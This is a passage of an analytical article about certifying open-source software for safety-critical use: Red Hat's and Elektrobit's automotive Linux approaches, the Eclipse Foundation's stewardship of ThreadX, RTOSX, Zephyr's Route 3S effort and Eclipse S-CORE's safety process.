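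### Who may change it, and which cars run it

Anyone may modify the source code, but the certificate does not cover modified versions. Customers must build their images from packages that Red Hat has compiled and signed. The community edition, AutoSD, contains many of the same features but has no ISO 26262 certificate.

For each release, Red Hat's engineers repeat the safety verification on every reference hardware platform. The company has automated many steps and expects recertification to take "only a fraction of the existing timeline". Red Hat (2025) adds that recertification is now part of the normal development and validation process. Neither statement gives a number of days. Automation can rerun tests quickly, but a person still has to judge whether a change has undermined the argument that the tests support.

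Red Hat limits the amount of change by staying on version 5.14 of the kernel and backporting selected improvements from the version 6 series. This makes recertification more manageable, but it somewhat weakens ELISA's argument based on community review of the mainline kernel. The more changes a company merges into an old version by itself, the more it has to rely on its own review for evidence.

Red Hat's responsibility is also limited. CentOS assigns the out-of-context claim for the operating system to Red Hat, the claim for the chip to the hardware vendor, and the certification of the finished implementation to the carmaker. A subscription includes a warranty and an indemnity for intellectual property. The indemnity protects a customer against a patent claim, for example, but does not protect a carmaker against a claim from an injured driver.

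Red Hat planned the full release for the third quarter of 2025 and offers the system by subscription, but cars that run it are harder to find. In 2022 General Motors intended to use it under its Ultifi software platform. In May 2026 Red Hat (2026) announced that Nissan "selects" the system as the foundation of its next central vehicle computer. The version on Red Hat's own website refers instead to Nissan's "evaluation" of the system and changes a Nissan manager's "We chose Red Hat" to "We work with Red Hat".

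Nissan has also agreed with Honda to develop a common in-vehicle operating system for use from fiscal year 2029, and Honda's announcement doesn't mention Red Hat. The truck group TRATON (2026), which owns Scania and MAN, said in September 2026 that it "plans to incorporate" Red Hat's system. None of these announcements mentions a vehicle already on sale with Red Hat's system. Red Hat (2026) was still adding to the product in October 2026, when it announced work with Ferrous Systems on safety-qualified tools for the programming language Rust.

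### Elektrobit and emlix: supervising the kernel

emlix thinks that this whole effort is misdirected. It describes attempts to make Linux dependable as reverse engineering under a politer name, which engineers must repeat for every new release. Its alternative, which Elektrobit sells as EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications, leaves the kernel alone and detects when it misbehaves.

A kernel normally has complete power over the memory of every program it runs. Elektrobit takes some of that power away by running Linux in a virtual machine, on top of a small hypervisor that the kernel cannot alter. The system then works roughly as follows:

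1. The hypervisor uses protection features of Arm processors to restrict what the kernel can do to the safety program. (The main one is presumably the second layer of memory permissions that Arm chips reserve for a hypervisor.)
2. The kernel still has legitimate business with that program, such as giving it memory and starting or pausing it. A supervisor running in the hypervisor environment intercepts such actions and checks them, as Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for automotive* describes.
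3. If the supervisor cannot confirm that the program's data are intact, it signals a fault.
4. The integrator decides what the machine does about the signal.

The claim is therefore only that either the safety program executes correctly or the system reports that it has not. Because this does not depend on the kernel being free of bugs, a kernel patch needs no reassessment. According to Fraunhofer (2024), the supervisor, the hypervisor, the libraries that the safety program uses, and the program itself must still meet the safety standards. All of these are far smaller than Linux, and their owners decide when to change them.

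How far the supervisor has to be trusted depends on how often the kernel fails. Suppose that Linux fails every 50,000 hours, the upper end of the range that Pierce gave in 2002, and that every failure would be dangerous if nobody noticed it. If the supervisor detects a share *c* of the failures, the rate of undetected ones is

(1 − c) × 1/50,000 per hour

To bring this below one per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, *c* must be at least 95%. The standards do not require such a calculation for software, and a modern kernel may be much better or worse than Pierce's figure. But the calculation shows why Elektrobit has to argue that its supervisor seldom misses harmful kernel failures, whereas Red Hat has to argue that such failures are rare.

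TÜV Nord's assessment only partly supports the second argument. emlix calls it "very far-reaching" and says that it covered both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, the latter as a safety element out of context. TÜV Nord assessed a minimum viable product, and emlix was still developing a full version afterwards. A footnote on Elektrobit's product page describes the result as a "positive technical assessment feasibility report". When the hypervisor received its certificate from TÜV SÜD, Electronics Maker described the TÜV Nord result as clearing the way towards full certification. On that evidence, Elektrobit had a certified hypervisor in 2024 and a favourable opinion on the system built on top of it.

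The more basic limit is that detecting a fault does not keep the function running. A supervisor that reports corrupted data prevents a wrong output, but the car still lacks the right one. Elektrobit's technical paper *EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications* notes that the driver remains the final supervisor in driver assistance up to Level 2 of the industry's automation scale, even if the system fails. From Level 3, the system is responsible, so carmakers need redundant sensors and computers that can take over.

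The product's most ambitious customer is the driving-technology company Mobileye. It agreed to build Elektrobit's system into Mobileye Drive, a Level 4 platform for carmakers and robotaxi operators (Vimal, 2026, *Elektrobit and Mobileye partner on safety Linux for L4 autonomy*). A Level 4 vehicle cannot count on a driver to take over. The supervisor can signal to the rest of the vehicle that one computer has become untrustworthy, but other equipment has to bring the vehicle safely to a stop.

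Elektrobit's other announcements concern work at an earlier stage. In May 2026 it offered a bundle with middleware from ETAS for "early production evaluations and pilots" (Elektrobit, 2026). ETAS had previously welcomed Red Hat's certificates as a basis for the same kind of middleware, so at least one supplier is keeping open the option of working with either company.

### A warning light and a security patch

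The brake warning discussed earlier must appear within half a second of a fault, a requirement rated ASIL B. Linux draws the warning on the same screen as a map.

With Red Hat's system, the fault message arrives through the kernel's network code, the scheduler wakes the warning program, and the program draws the symbol through a display driver. The certificate covers the network code and the scheduler. Red Hat also certifies drivers that come with the kernel source, but if the chipmaker supplies its own display driver, the chipmaker must have it certified to at least ASIL B. The certificate must also cover the chip, and the first on its list was the Renesas R-Car S4. The integrator builds the warning program with Red Hat's qualified compiler, puts the map in the container, installs the external watchdog, and works through the other assumptions of use. The integrator then measures the half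 second on the real hardware while the map is busy.

With Elektrobit's system, the safety argument cannot rely on the kernel to deliver the message or wake the program, so the integrator has to make such failures detectable. The brake controller could send a message every tenth of a second even when nothing is wrong, each with a counter and a checksum so that the warning program can recognise a lost or altered one. A timer outside Linux could detect a warning program that never wakes. The supervisor protects the program's data in between.

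For the screen, emlix proposes a separate display layer that other programs cannot overwrite. Critical information appears there only after the safety program does a final check. If any check fails, the cluster lights a separate physical lamp. Elektrobit (2026) planned to show its system in a safe cockpit demonstration with the chipmaker Telechips that March.

Both designs are plausible for this function, largely because the fallback is simple. A driver who sees the spare lamp knows to stop, whatever has happened to the screen.

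A year later, kernel developers fix a security hole in the network code. In Red Hat's system, the fix changes certified code. Red Hat merges it into its own kernel, works out what else it could affect, reruns the verification on each hardware platform, and issues new signed packages under a renewed certificate. The carmaker then builds a new image, repeats its own checks and sends it to the cars, which can return to the previous image if the new one fails to start properly. Until Red Hat delivers the packages, the carmaker must either leave a known security hole open or compile the public fix itself and run a kernel outside the certificate, which leaves its safety claim unsupported. The recertification time therefore matters a great deal, but it is unpublished.

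With Elektrobit's system, the carmaker can take the ordinary fix as soon as it passes functional tests, because the safety claim does not cover the network code. emlix still performs an impact analysis for its customers to check that changes do not affect safety-critical properties. This seems wise, because a major kernel upgrade might change how memory is handled, and the supervisor might then need changes that do fall under the standards.

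A bad patch would make the system less available. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day and the kernel disrupts the warning program once in 50,000 hours, about 20 drivers a day will see the spare lamp. If a patch makes the kernel ten times less stable, the figure rises to 200. Nobody is in danger as long as the supervisor and the lamp work, but the carmaker would have to consider a recall. If the program were steering a driverless car, each of those 200 events would trigger the backup system.

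### Codethink: assessing the method

Codethink starts from how people build software, whatever that software is. Its Trustable Software Framework is an open project at the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, it organises the evidence under six headings, which it calls tenets. In rough terms they ask:

- where the software and its parts came from (provenance);
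- whether developers can build it again from its sources and get the same result (construction);
- how they control and review modifications (changes);
- what the software must do and must not do (expectations);
- what tests and operation have shown (results);
- how strongly all this supports the claim (confidence).

Gallian and Lindwedel (2025), in *Eclipse SDV in 2025*, describe how the framework connects them. Developers write short statements and keep them in a Git repository, the kind of version-controlled store used for source code. Links between the statements form a graph that leads from a high-level expectation to concrete evidence. For the dashboard, "the cluster shows every brake fault within half a second" might rest on a statement about message handling, which rests on a test result. The links never form a loop, so no statement can support itself. Because the argument has a version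 history like the code's, an assessor can see which evidence belonged to which release. This addresses the weak traceability that assessors find in open projects.

The framework also aims to quantify risk, which requires somebody to judge how well each piece of evidence supports its statement and then combine the judgements. Gallian and Lindwedel do not give the rule for combining them, and the choice of rule makes a large difference. If a claim needs four supporting statements to be true, and confidence is 0.9 in three of them and 0.1 in the fourth, the average is a respectable 0.7. The lowest value is 0.1, and if the four are independent, the probability that all hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.07. For a safety claim, the last two figures are much more informative. No rule can make up for a statement the developers left out, so a graph with no statement about a frozen screen can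 score well even if the dashboard is unsafe.

exida assessed the framework and its reference implementation against the process objectives of IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. It concluded that the approach meets, and in many cases exceeds, the rigour that IEC 61508 expects of software at SIL 3. Gallian and Lindwedel report the same assessment as a success at ASIL D. The two grades belong to different scales, though engineers often treat them as roughly comparable, so the reports need not conflict.

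Readers can mistake both for a product's grade. An integrity level applies to a function in a particular use, such as controlling a vehicle's brakes, and a development method performs no such function. exida found that an organisation following the reference model can measure its progress towards a future certification. The organisation would still have to analyse its hazards, produce the evidence and submit a product. Codethink's chairman, Paul Sherwood, seems comfortable with this, and said that the company was focused on engineering, "not simply collecting certificates".

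The distinction also applies to CTRL OS, Codethink's own Linux-based operating system. A carmaker that wanted to use CTRL OS to display the brake warning would need a safety argument for that function, covering a specific version on a specific chip, and a company willing to sign that argument.

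## ThreadX: a certified operating system is given to a foundation

Red Hat's and Elektrobit's safety claims stay useful only while someone maintains their products. In 2023 Microsoft decided to stop maintaining ThreadX, a small operating system that already had safety certificates, and gave it to the Eclipse Foundation, which also hosts Codethink's framework.

ThreadX is a real-time operating system, meaning that it responds to events within a predictable time. It runs on the small processors inside medical devices, railway equipment and home appliances. The software company Express Logic launched it in 1997, and Microsoft acquired it in 2019 and renamed it Azure RTOS. The foundation says ThreadX runs on more than 12 billion devices.

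ThreadX was much easier to assess than Linux because it was small and one company wrote it to a plan. According to Electronic Specifier's *Express Logic's ThreadX RTOS Certified for Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, SGS-TÜV Saar evaluated Express Logic's development process for version 5.6. Microsoft later held certificates up to SIL 4 and ASIL D, the highest grades. The Eclipse Foundation (2024) lists Route 3S and clause 12 of ISO 26262-8 among the clauses the certificates were based on, so ThreadX used the same routes that an open project would.

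### What Microsoft handed over

The Eclipse Foundation's *ThreadX Initiative* (2023), a slide deck for prospective members, records that Microsoft intended to leave the business by April 2024. The foundation planned to keep the existing certificates, adapt its own development process to functional safety, and hire assessors for future releases. It estimated a budget of 1.5 to 2 million euros, apparently per year, and asked founding members for up to 400,000 euros a year each for at least three years. Four companies paying the maximum would have been enough, and Microsoft already had four large chipmakers as partners.

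Microsoft contributed three things:

- the code, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it with almost no conditions;
- the tests, including 107 small programs that exercise the kernel from outside;
- the copyright in the safety documents, which Microsoft had licensed to customers for a fee.

Device makers gained a good deal from the code's new MIT licence. *Former Microsoft operating system*, from heise online, reports that Microsoft's old terms limited free use to internal development, testing and evaluation. But the maker of a safety product also needs the safety manual, which the MIT licence did not cover.

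### Charging for the manuals

Microsoft told a customer that the document package had previously cost about $30,000. The fee bought a permanent licence to everything Microsoft produced in a 12-month period, for any number of products.

Some users expected the foundation to drop the charge. Robbel (2023), in *About the safety deliverables of ThredX 6.1.1*, pointed out that the foundation's FAQ had said the documents "will be made available royalty-free under an open license". In the same exchange, Frédéric Desbiens, who manages the foundation's embedded-software programmes, told an engineer from Yokogawa Electric that access would probably not be free, because certification costs money. Robbel replied that open documents were the main reason to consider ThreadX, and proposed as a compromise that the foundation open Microsoft's existing documents and charge only for later updates.

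The compromise would have left the foundation with nothing to sell until it had certified a new version, and it needed the sales to pay for that certification. Desbiens later explained in the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse ThreadX* that outside assessors examine both the code and the process behind it, and "do not work for free". At Microsoft's old price, the foundation would have to sell very roughly 50 to 70 packages a year to raise the whole budget in its slides. That budget also covered marketing and finding developers, so paying for certification alone would take fewer sales.

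Mike Milinkovich, executive director of the Eclipse Foundation, set out the licensing plan in its *Proposal* of January 2024. A public project would maintain the manuals under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, which Milinkovich acknowledged is not an open-source licence. Members would buy a separate commercial licence to certify their own products, and the highest tier, meant for hardware companies, would let them pass those rights on to customers. Contributors to the manuals would give the foundation an exclusive licence so that it could act against anyone who used them without paying.

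The working group that was meant to run this seems never to have started. In October 2024 the foundation instead launched the ThreadX Alliance, a paid programme also open to companies outside the foundation. A company has to join before it can buy the documents, and *Announcing the ThreadX Alliance* (Desbiens, 2024) lists future certifications as one use of the revenue. *The Eclipse Foundation Launches ThreadX Alliance to Champion the Growth and Sustainability* (Harris, 2024) says that members can read the manuals for non-commercial purposes, and that a licence to certify a product costs extra. This access looks narrower than under the January plan, which would have let the public read the manuals.

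The Eclipse Foundation argues that ThreadX is still cheaper than a proprietary system. Its *Eclipse ThreadX at Embedded World 2025* (2025) promises no charge per developer and "transparent, scalable certification fees". Some prospective customers had trouble finding out what the fees were. Ryan Casling (2024), in *Thread X support*, had read in some places that the documents cost $30,000 and in others that they were free. Leitner, writing in *ThreadX v6.4.2 is now available* in August 2025, was considering a $5,000 membership and still had to ask how to buy the documents and what they cost.

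### Nine months without a seller

The certificates named Microsoft, and only SGS-TÜV Saar could transfer them. The foundation released its first version, 6.4.1, on 28 February 2024. In April, Desbiens hoped to open document sales to non-members by the end of June (*threadx for functional safety applications*, 2024). In July, Desbiens reported that the transfer had begun in May and was still pending (*Questions about ThreadX Safety Level Qualification*, 2024). By late August, Desbiens was telling people that nobody could have the documents until the assessor had finished (*Safety artifacts availability*, 2024). The transfer was still pending on 17 September, but by mid-November the foundation was offering the package for sale.

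This delay hurt new customers. Two of the companies asking were developing railway equipment, one of them a fire-detection system that needed at least SIL 2. They could download the code but could not buy the evidence that went with it.

Existing customers were better off. UL, a testing company, had tentatively approved a product from Leitner's employer based on the old certificates, and the employer asked whether those certificates still counted. Desbiens (2024), in *ThreadX*, answered that anyone with a valid Microsoft licence for version 6.1.1 could keep using Microsoft's documents and certificates. This makes sense because a new owner does not change the code or the test results. However, Microsoft could not hand over a staff to produce the next certificate.

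The foundation leaves the implementer to decide whether ThreadX suits a particular use. It also did not take over responsibility for what customers build. Red Hat similarly leaves certification of the finished system to the carmaker.

### The deleted file format

FileX, the part of ThreadX that stores files, used to support exFAT, a format common on memory cards. Microsoft holds patents on exFAT and did not want to license them for free, so it removed exFAT from FileX before the handover. SGS-TÜV Saar decided that the removal invalidated the FileX certificate, although the rest of the code was unchanged.

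Users learned this late. In July 2024 Dana Vede (2024), a process engineer at the foundation, told the mailing list in *ThreadX* that the certificates covered FileX. But FileX was not on Microsoft's list of certified components, which Wick (2024) had posted in March in *threadx for functional safety applications*. In September 2025 a user noticed that a diagram showed FileX as certified while the Alliance's website had no certificate for it. Desbiens (2025), in *FileX Safety Certificate*, then explained what had happened and promised to correct the diagrams. Anyone who had relied on Vede's answer could have spent 14 months designing a product around an uncertified file system.

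Route 3S does treat removing unneeded functions as a good way to stop them interfering, but the applicant removes them before testing what is left. Deleting code after testing can break the code that remains, for instance if a shared routine relied on the deleted part to set up a buffer. An impact analysis and a fresh run of the tests might well have shown that FileX was fine, but somebody would have had to do that work and pay the assessor to check it, and Microsoft was leaving. The foundation couldn't restore the deleted code because it had no right to the patents.

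### Certifying 6.4.1 while 6.5.1 is out

Wick's list gives a different certified version for each component:

| Component | What it does | Certified version |
|---|---|---|
| ThreadX | Runs tasks on one processor core | 6.1.1 |
| ThreadX SMP | Runs tasks on several cores | 6.1.3 |
| GUIX | Draws the user interface | 6.1.7 |
| NetX Duo | Handles network connections | 6.1.9 |
| USBX | Handles USB devices | 6.1.11 |
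| FileX | Stores files | None |

The certified kernel dates from 2020. Bill Lamie, who co-wrote the original ThreadX, told a Honeywell engineer in July 2024 that "each new version of ThreadX must be recertified", and the foundation tells manufacturers to use only certified versions. At least one user, Bagaporo in *Clarification on 6.1.1 License*, chose the old version 6.1.1 because it was the latest certified one, but found Microsoft's old licence still attached to it. Desbiens (2025) confirmed there that the MIT licence applies to every release in the foundation's repositories.

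The foundation chose 6.4.1 as the next version to certify, a conservative choice because it had no technical changes from Microsoft's last release. When the Honeywell engineer asked who would pay to keep certification current, Desbiens replied that the pace would depend on how much time the project's committers had and on sales of the documents. The foundation therefore has to sell documents for a 2020 kernel to certify a newer one, and those documents become less attractive to buyers every year.

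ThreadX also had few people to work on it. Desbiens (2025), who had volunteered to take over as project lead, wrote in *Eclipse ThreadX* that most of the core committers knew ThreadX well but lacked experience of open-source projects, and that he himself was not an embedded engineer by trade. A year later, Desbiens (2026), in *Where to get Common Criteria EAL report*, described the team working on certification as "very small". In 2026 the team planned to certify version 6.4.1 and finish a security assessment that Microsoft had abandoned.

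Ordinary development went much better. The project moved to quarterly releases in late 2025. The Eclipse Foundation's *ThreadX v6.5.1 is now available!* (2026) credits 14 organisations, among them Amazon, Alibaba and Rockwell Automation, and 18 first-time contributors for that version. Work then started on 6.5.2. Companies readily contribute support for a chip they use or a fix for a bug that affects them, but these contributions do not help with the certificate for 6.4.1, and the certified code becomes more outdated with each release.

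In March 2026 one user asked for a certification date, and another asked in April. Desbiens (2026), in *Safety certification of 6.4.x timeline*, replied that the project was "still on track" to certify 6.4.1 that year and that he could not share more. The foundation does not appear to have announced a certificate by early December. A certificate issued before the end of the year would cover a version that is almost three years old.

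The age of the certified code is also a security problem. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-103416* (2026) describes a critical flaw in NetX Duo's code for TLS 1.3, a protocol for encrypted connections. The flaw lets the program write outside the memory set aside for it and affects versions 6.5.1 and earlier. Taken literally, that range includes both the certified 6.1.9 and the 6.4.1 that the foundation is trying to certify.

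The Eclipse Foundation's policy is to issue urgent fixes for the latest release (*Eclipse ThreadX*, 2025). A manufacturer using version 6.1.9 may be able to turn off TLS 1.3. Otherwise it must leave the vulnerability unfixed or patch the code itself, and after the FileX ruling it cannot safely assume that the certificate would still cover the patched code. Red Hat's customers face a similar wait for a certified fix, but they pay a company to deliver one.

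### RTOSX: the original authors sell a certified version

Lamie now runs RTOSX, which sells an alternative to ThreadX. Its staff include the original authors from Express Logic. In January 2025 RTOSX announced that SGS-TÜV Saar had certified its kernel to SIL 4 and ASIL D, the same grades as the old ThreadX certificates. RTOSX took the latest Eclipse release, rewrote much of its structure and added run-time checks on the system's own data. RTOSX says existing ThreadX programs will run on its kernel without changes.

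The MIT licence allows all of this. The foundation's manuals are under a non-commercial licence, so a competitor cannot sell them, but people who know the code can still write their own. RTOSX can also keep using improvements from the open project without helping to pay for their certification.

RTOSX got its certificate within a year of the foundation's first release, from the same assessor and for closely related code. This suggests that the foundation's obstacle has been a shortage of money and experienced staff, not the code. The comparison isn't exact, because RTOSX restructured the code before the assessment and its certificate covers only the kernel, while the foundation's older certificates also cover networking, USB and graphics. RTOSX's parent company, PX5 (2026), has since had its own file system and network software certified.

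A device maker who wants a certified ThreadX therefore has to pay for it, even though the code is free. The foundation sells documents for the 2020 kernel with community support, while RTOSX sells a kernel certified in 2025 with professional support and protection against intellectual-property claims. Every customer who chooses RTOSX leaves the foundation with less money to certify 6.4.1.

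## Zephyr and Eclipse S-CORE: safety processes inside an open project

ThreadX has very few people to renew its safety certificates. Zephyr, an open-source operating system for the same kind of small device, has plenty of people but no certificate. The Zephyr Project's *Zephyr RTOS 4.5 is out!* credits 1,230 contributors to the October 2026 release. A few of them also write safety requirements and review each other's documents on GitHub, much as they do with code. Eclipse S-CORE, a software platform that car-industry firms founded in 2024, goes further by setting rules about who is competent to approve a safety-related change.

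### 15,000 lines out of 2.4 million

Zephyr aims to get a SIL 3 certificate by Route 3S for a small part of its code. The safety scope is about 15,000 lines out of more than 2.4 million, or 0.6%, according to a talk by Zephyr's safety architect, Tobias Kästner, which the IT company inovex summarises in *Zephyr's Roadmap to a Pre-Certified Kernel for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026). The scope covers the kernel's services, system start-up and the interfaces that programs call. The original plan, which Hibberd announced in *Zephyr Project RTOS* (2019), already left out drivers, power management and the file system.

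Without such a limit, the project's goal of complete test coverage would be unachievable, but the integrator then has to find evidence for everything else in the product. Sekar's *Turning the Ignition on Safety* gives an example from the consultancy Linumiz, in which a tyre-pressure sensor sends a reading over the car's network and a dashboard warning lights up. The network driver is outside Zephyr's scope, so Linumiz wrote its own hazard analysis, requirements and 21 tests, mainly for sending a message and setting the network's speed. One of Sekar's slides already calls the kernel "certified", although it was not.

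The integrator must also work out which parts of Zephyr the product really uses, as Bagnara, Bourjilat and colleagues, in *Zephyr*, point out. (Bagnara's company, BUGSENG, sells a tool for this.)

Zephyr keeps its code in three types of branch. New work goes into the main branch. From time to time the project declares a long-term support release, which then gets its own branch and receives mostly fixes. The auditable branch holds the code that goes to the certifier, and ideally nobody changes it.

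In 2022, BUGSENG engineers paid by the Linux Foundation worked to bring the auditable branch of Zephyr 2.7 into line with selected rules from MISRA C, a widely used set of restrictions on the C language. In five months they cut violations from about 500,000 to under 10,000. But the main branch still had the old code, so the next release would have needed the same work. In *Zephyr*, Stewart lists this among the lessons of a first attempt and concludes that such changes have to go into the main branch. The project merged BUGSENG's changes there in 2024 and signed a contract in late 2025 for a tool to check new patches. In July 2026 it was still working out how to enforce the rules.

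Xen, an open-source hypervisor, has made a similar change to its coding rules. Its maintainers reviewed MISRA C and adopted the rules they found reasonable for the whole hypervisor, documenting exceptions where a rule would make the code worse. These rules apply even to contributors with no interest in cars or factories, and they keep the code from drifting away from what a certifier expects. Following them supplies only part of the evidence for certification, so a company that wants to certify Xen must still produce the rest. The minutes of Zephyr's safety working group (Zephyr Project, *2025*, 2025) list Xen and ELISA as possible partners in qualifying gcov, a free tool that measures how much of the code the tests run.

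### What the concept approval grants

In January 2025 the Zephyr Project announced that it had obtained written concept approval for the kernel in 2024. It did not name the certification authority. The approval completes only Phase 1 of the two-phase assessment.

| | What the certifier examines |
|---|---|
| Phase 1, concept | The plans and strategy, the scope, and the high-level requirements and architecture |
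| Phase 2, detail | Complete requirements, safety analysis, links between requirements, code and tests, and test results and coverage |

Stewart explained the result in TFiR's May 2026 interview *How Zephyr RTOS Solves Safety Certification, SBOM, and Edge AI*, saying the authority could issue a certificate "if we can do what we say we want to do". This is useful to the members who pay for the work, because they now know that the certifier accepts Route 3S for a project of this kind and will not reject the whole approach after they have spent the money.

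But the certifier judged only a plan for producing evidence, most of which did not yet exist. It did not find that Zephyr's code meets SIL 3, or any other level. A manufacturer therefore cannot cite the approval in its safety case as proof that the kernel works, and it has to do as much work on the kernel as it would have before 2024.

Despite the approval, the scope was not fully settled. In August 2025 the working group had not yet decided whether to include the scheduler, the part of the kernel that chooses which task runs next. A claim that an alarm will sound in time depends on the scheduler. The Zephyr Project's safety overview still listed the certification scope as "TBD" in July 2026, though Kästner's figure of 15,000 lines suggests that the members had largely agreed on it by then and nobody had updated the page.

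### A bug fix on its way to a safety release

Suppose an infusion pump uses a Zephyr queue to pass alarms from the task that reads the sensors to the task that sounds the buzzer. A developer finds that the queue can lose an item if a timeout expires at exactly the wrong moment. Under the project's process, the fix would travel roughly like this:

1. The developer proposes the fix on the main branch. Maintainers review it, the automatic tests run, and the maintainers merge it, perhaps within days. The safety architect should take part in the discussion because the queue is in scope. The fix goes out in the next ordinary release.
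2. The auditable branch still contains the bug. The Safety Committee and the architect decide whether the fix should go into the long-term support release and from there into the auditable branch. They can port the code, change only the safety documents (for example, by telling manufacturers not to use timeouts with a queue), or do both.
3. If they port the code, engineers follow the links from the changed file to its requirements and tests. Zephyr builds two other kinds of list on the same queue code, so the requirements and tests for those come in too. If no requirement covers the timeout, somebody writes one, and a test for it.
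4. The engineers rerun the tests and file the results. If the fix added an "if" statement, the tests must now reach both of its outcomes.
5. The certification body examines the new evidence, and the project publishes a safety release.
6. The pump's maker analyses what the change means for the pump, repeats its own tests and updates the devices.

The first step may take a few days. The others could take months, and the pump has the bug during all that time. Sekar describes porting a fix as re-review, re-trace and re-test.

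Step 3 also assumes that the links exist. Bagnara and colleagues found in November 2025 that Zephyr's main source code did not yet contain requirement identifiers, and that traceability was only a proof of concept. Without the links, an engineer has to work out by hand which requirements a change could affect, and may miss one.

A team could manage this for one bug, but version 4.5 contains 18,075 commits. Drivers, boards and networking account for 64.5% of them, and most of those changes don't affect the safety scope. The remaining 35.5% covers six areas, and the kernel and processor-specific code together come fifth in the project's list. If the list runs from largest to smallest, their share is at most a fifth of that 35.5%, which is about 7% of all commits, or about 1,300. Somebody has to decide whether each one matters to the auditable branch. The work gets harder as the branch ages,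 because a fix for the new kernel may not fit the old one.

The project addresses this by keeping the requirements and tests on the main branch and updating them along with the code. A new auditable branch would then start with most of its evidence in place, which inovex calls "continuous certifiability". This should make the second certificate much cheaper than the first. It helps the pump's maker less, because the maker still has to wait for the committee, the tests and the certifier.

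Zephyr has decided not to hold up releases until the safety work catches up, though doing so could close the gap. According to the safety overview, safety "should not block the project", and according to the working group's minutes, releases may go out without a safety review. This seems right for a system that also runs keyboards and hearing aids, whose makers would gain little from the delay, but it means the safety team is always behind. In October, a talk at Open Source Summit Europe (2026) described growing demand for a certified Zephyr alongside "a lot of pushback" from developers who doubt that open source and safety rules are compatible.

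### Who does the safety work on Zephyr

Stewart's slides split the work between two groups. The Safety Committee, open only to top-tier members and people with safety or staff roles, chooses the scope, deals with the certifier and owns the certification documents. The working group, which anyone can join, writes requirements, links them to code and extends the tests. The safety manager, safety chair or safety architect must approve any change to the requirements, according to the Zephyr Project's *Safety Requirements*. Stewart hopes companies will eventually contribute the analysis of their own drivers, so that the safety scope grows the same way the code does.

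Attendance at the working group has been low so far, with between three and ten participants at most meetings in the second half of 2025. By late July the group had finished the requirements for one component, the queue, and approved those for three more. In September it put requirements aside until it had written down its processes. A complete example, from a queue requirement through to its tests, slipped from May to December. Members complained that reviewers aimed for perfection and held up other people's work. Some had begun using AI to draft requirements, which a person then reworked and reviewed.

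Zephyr's certification schedule has slipped by years. Hibberd expected in 2019 to submit that year's long-term support release for SIL 3 and ASIL D. In 2022 Pappler and Hein, the project's safety manager and safety chair, planned full compliance with IEC 61508 by the end of 2023. Stewart reported in December 2025 that the project was moving on to Phase 2, and confirmed in May 2026 that Zephyr had no certificate. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) lists no certification for either Zephyr or S-CORE. At the start of December 2026 Zephyr still appeared to be in Phase 2.

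### S-CORE's safety plan

S-CORE (Safe Open Vehicle Core) is middleware, the layer between a car's operating system and its applications. It passes messages between programs, stores their settings and detects when one has stopped. According to Eclipse S-CORE's *Handbook*, the founders share it because each carmaker spends heavily on building such a layer and customers never notice the difference.

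Zephyr's volunteers are writing requirements for code that already exists. S-CORE's members instead want every module to follow a process based on ISO 26262, up to ASIL B, with separate qualification for outside open-source components. This avoids much of the reconstruction that Route 3S requires, but it must cover far more code. *Eclipse S-CORE and AoUs to the Operating System* (Ahmann, 2026) shows the project growing to about 1.2 million lines by April 2026, 80 times Zephyr's safety scope. That count may include tests and tools.

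Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform Safety Plan*, still a draft in April 2026, ties competence to the right to accept a change:

| Role | What the person may do | What the person must show |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Propose changes | Nothing |
| Committer | Merge changes | A record of good contributions, and training in ISO 26262 |
| Owner of safety-related files | Approve or refuse changes to those files | One year of relevant professional practice in safety software |
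| Safety manager | Plan and track the safety work, and check the others' qualifications | Committer status |

Anyone may contribute, and the plan calls a contributor's competence in safety "irrelevant" because a contributor cannot merge anything. Committers can meet the training requirement with at least 16 hours of instruction from a trusted provider, or a course on an equivalent standard. They can instead take the project's own course, for which the plan sets no minimum length. The safety manager records who has qualified, and digital signatures confirm each committer's identity.

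This is a good answer to the "competent staff" problem that assessors find in open projects. S-CORE cannot train everyone who might send a patch, but it can train the much smaller number of people who decide which patches to accept. Two days of training may not be enough. The year of practice required of file owners is probably the stronger safeguard, because they see every change to the files where a mistake could hurt someone.

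The arrangement relies heavily on review, though. A reviewer can see what a patch changes more easily than what its author failed to consider. If a contributor who has never thought about timing designs a new way of passing messages, the reviewer may check every line and still not ask what happens when two messages arrive at the same time. The required safety analysis might catch this if someone with the right knowledge does it.

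S-CORE's assumptions of use also require the operating system to prevent spatial interference between programs, and the hardware to include some form of external supervision. Protection against temporal interference is optional, so the dashboard's integrator would have to keep a busy map from delaying the brake warning. Elektrobit has shown S-CORE running with its supervised Linux.

### Seven audits, and version 1.0

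exida had audited S-CORE seven times by June 2026. Ahmann lists the subjects of the first six:

1. change management and safety management;
2. requirements, architecture and verification;
3. implementation and testing, plus earlier findings;
4. configuration, releases, problem reports and tools;
5. safety analysis and quality management;
6. corrections to earlier findings, and a review of pilot samples.

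Having an assessor look at the process this early is sensible, because rules are much easier to change before a lot of code depends on them. The third and sixth audits returned to earlier findings, so exida had evidently found things to correct. However, the slides do not give those findings, so an outsider cannot tell whether they were serious. According to the safety plan, in April 2026 the project had no quality management system, and its organisation had not reached "a mature level yet".

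S-CORE 1.0 is due in December 2026 and should let carmakers begin developing production vehicles with it. Version 2.0 is due in 2028, for cars that enter production in 2030. As of 9 November 2026, the newest release was 0.9. The project had earlier withdrawn version 0.6 because some of its modules did not work together.

With version 0.8, Eclipse S-CORE introduced stricter conditions for every module that will be part of 1.0. Each module needs complete and reviewed requirements, architecture documents and safety documents, some of which teams had been allowed to postpone. According to the project, reaching this gate meant only that the members had committed to the conditions, and meeting them would take several releases. The code still had QM status, not an ASIL. Version 1.0 could be released in December, but the members would have to finish many documents in a few months. Somebody could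 then certify that version, but the project does not claim that it would already have a certificate when released.

The Eclipse Foundation has written a general functional safety process for its projects, which provides for a Functional Safety Committee in each working group that develops safety-critical software. *Functional Safety Committee* (Vede, 2026) describes the one for vehicle software, which will advise the foundation and the projects and help with certification. Each of the group's strategic members gets a seat, and the committers together elect one representative. In May 2026 the committee still had to fill its seats, choose a chair and hold its first meeting. By then exida had been auditing S-CORE for many months.

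### One team with many employers

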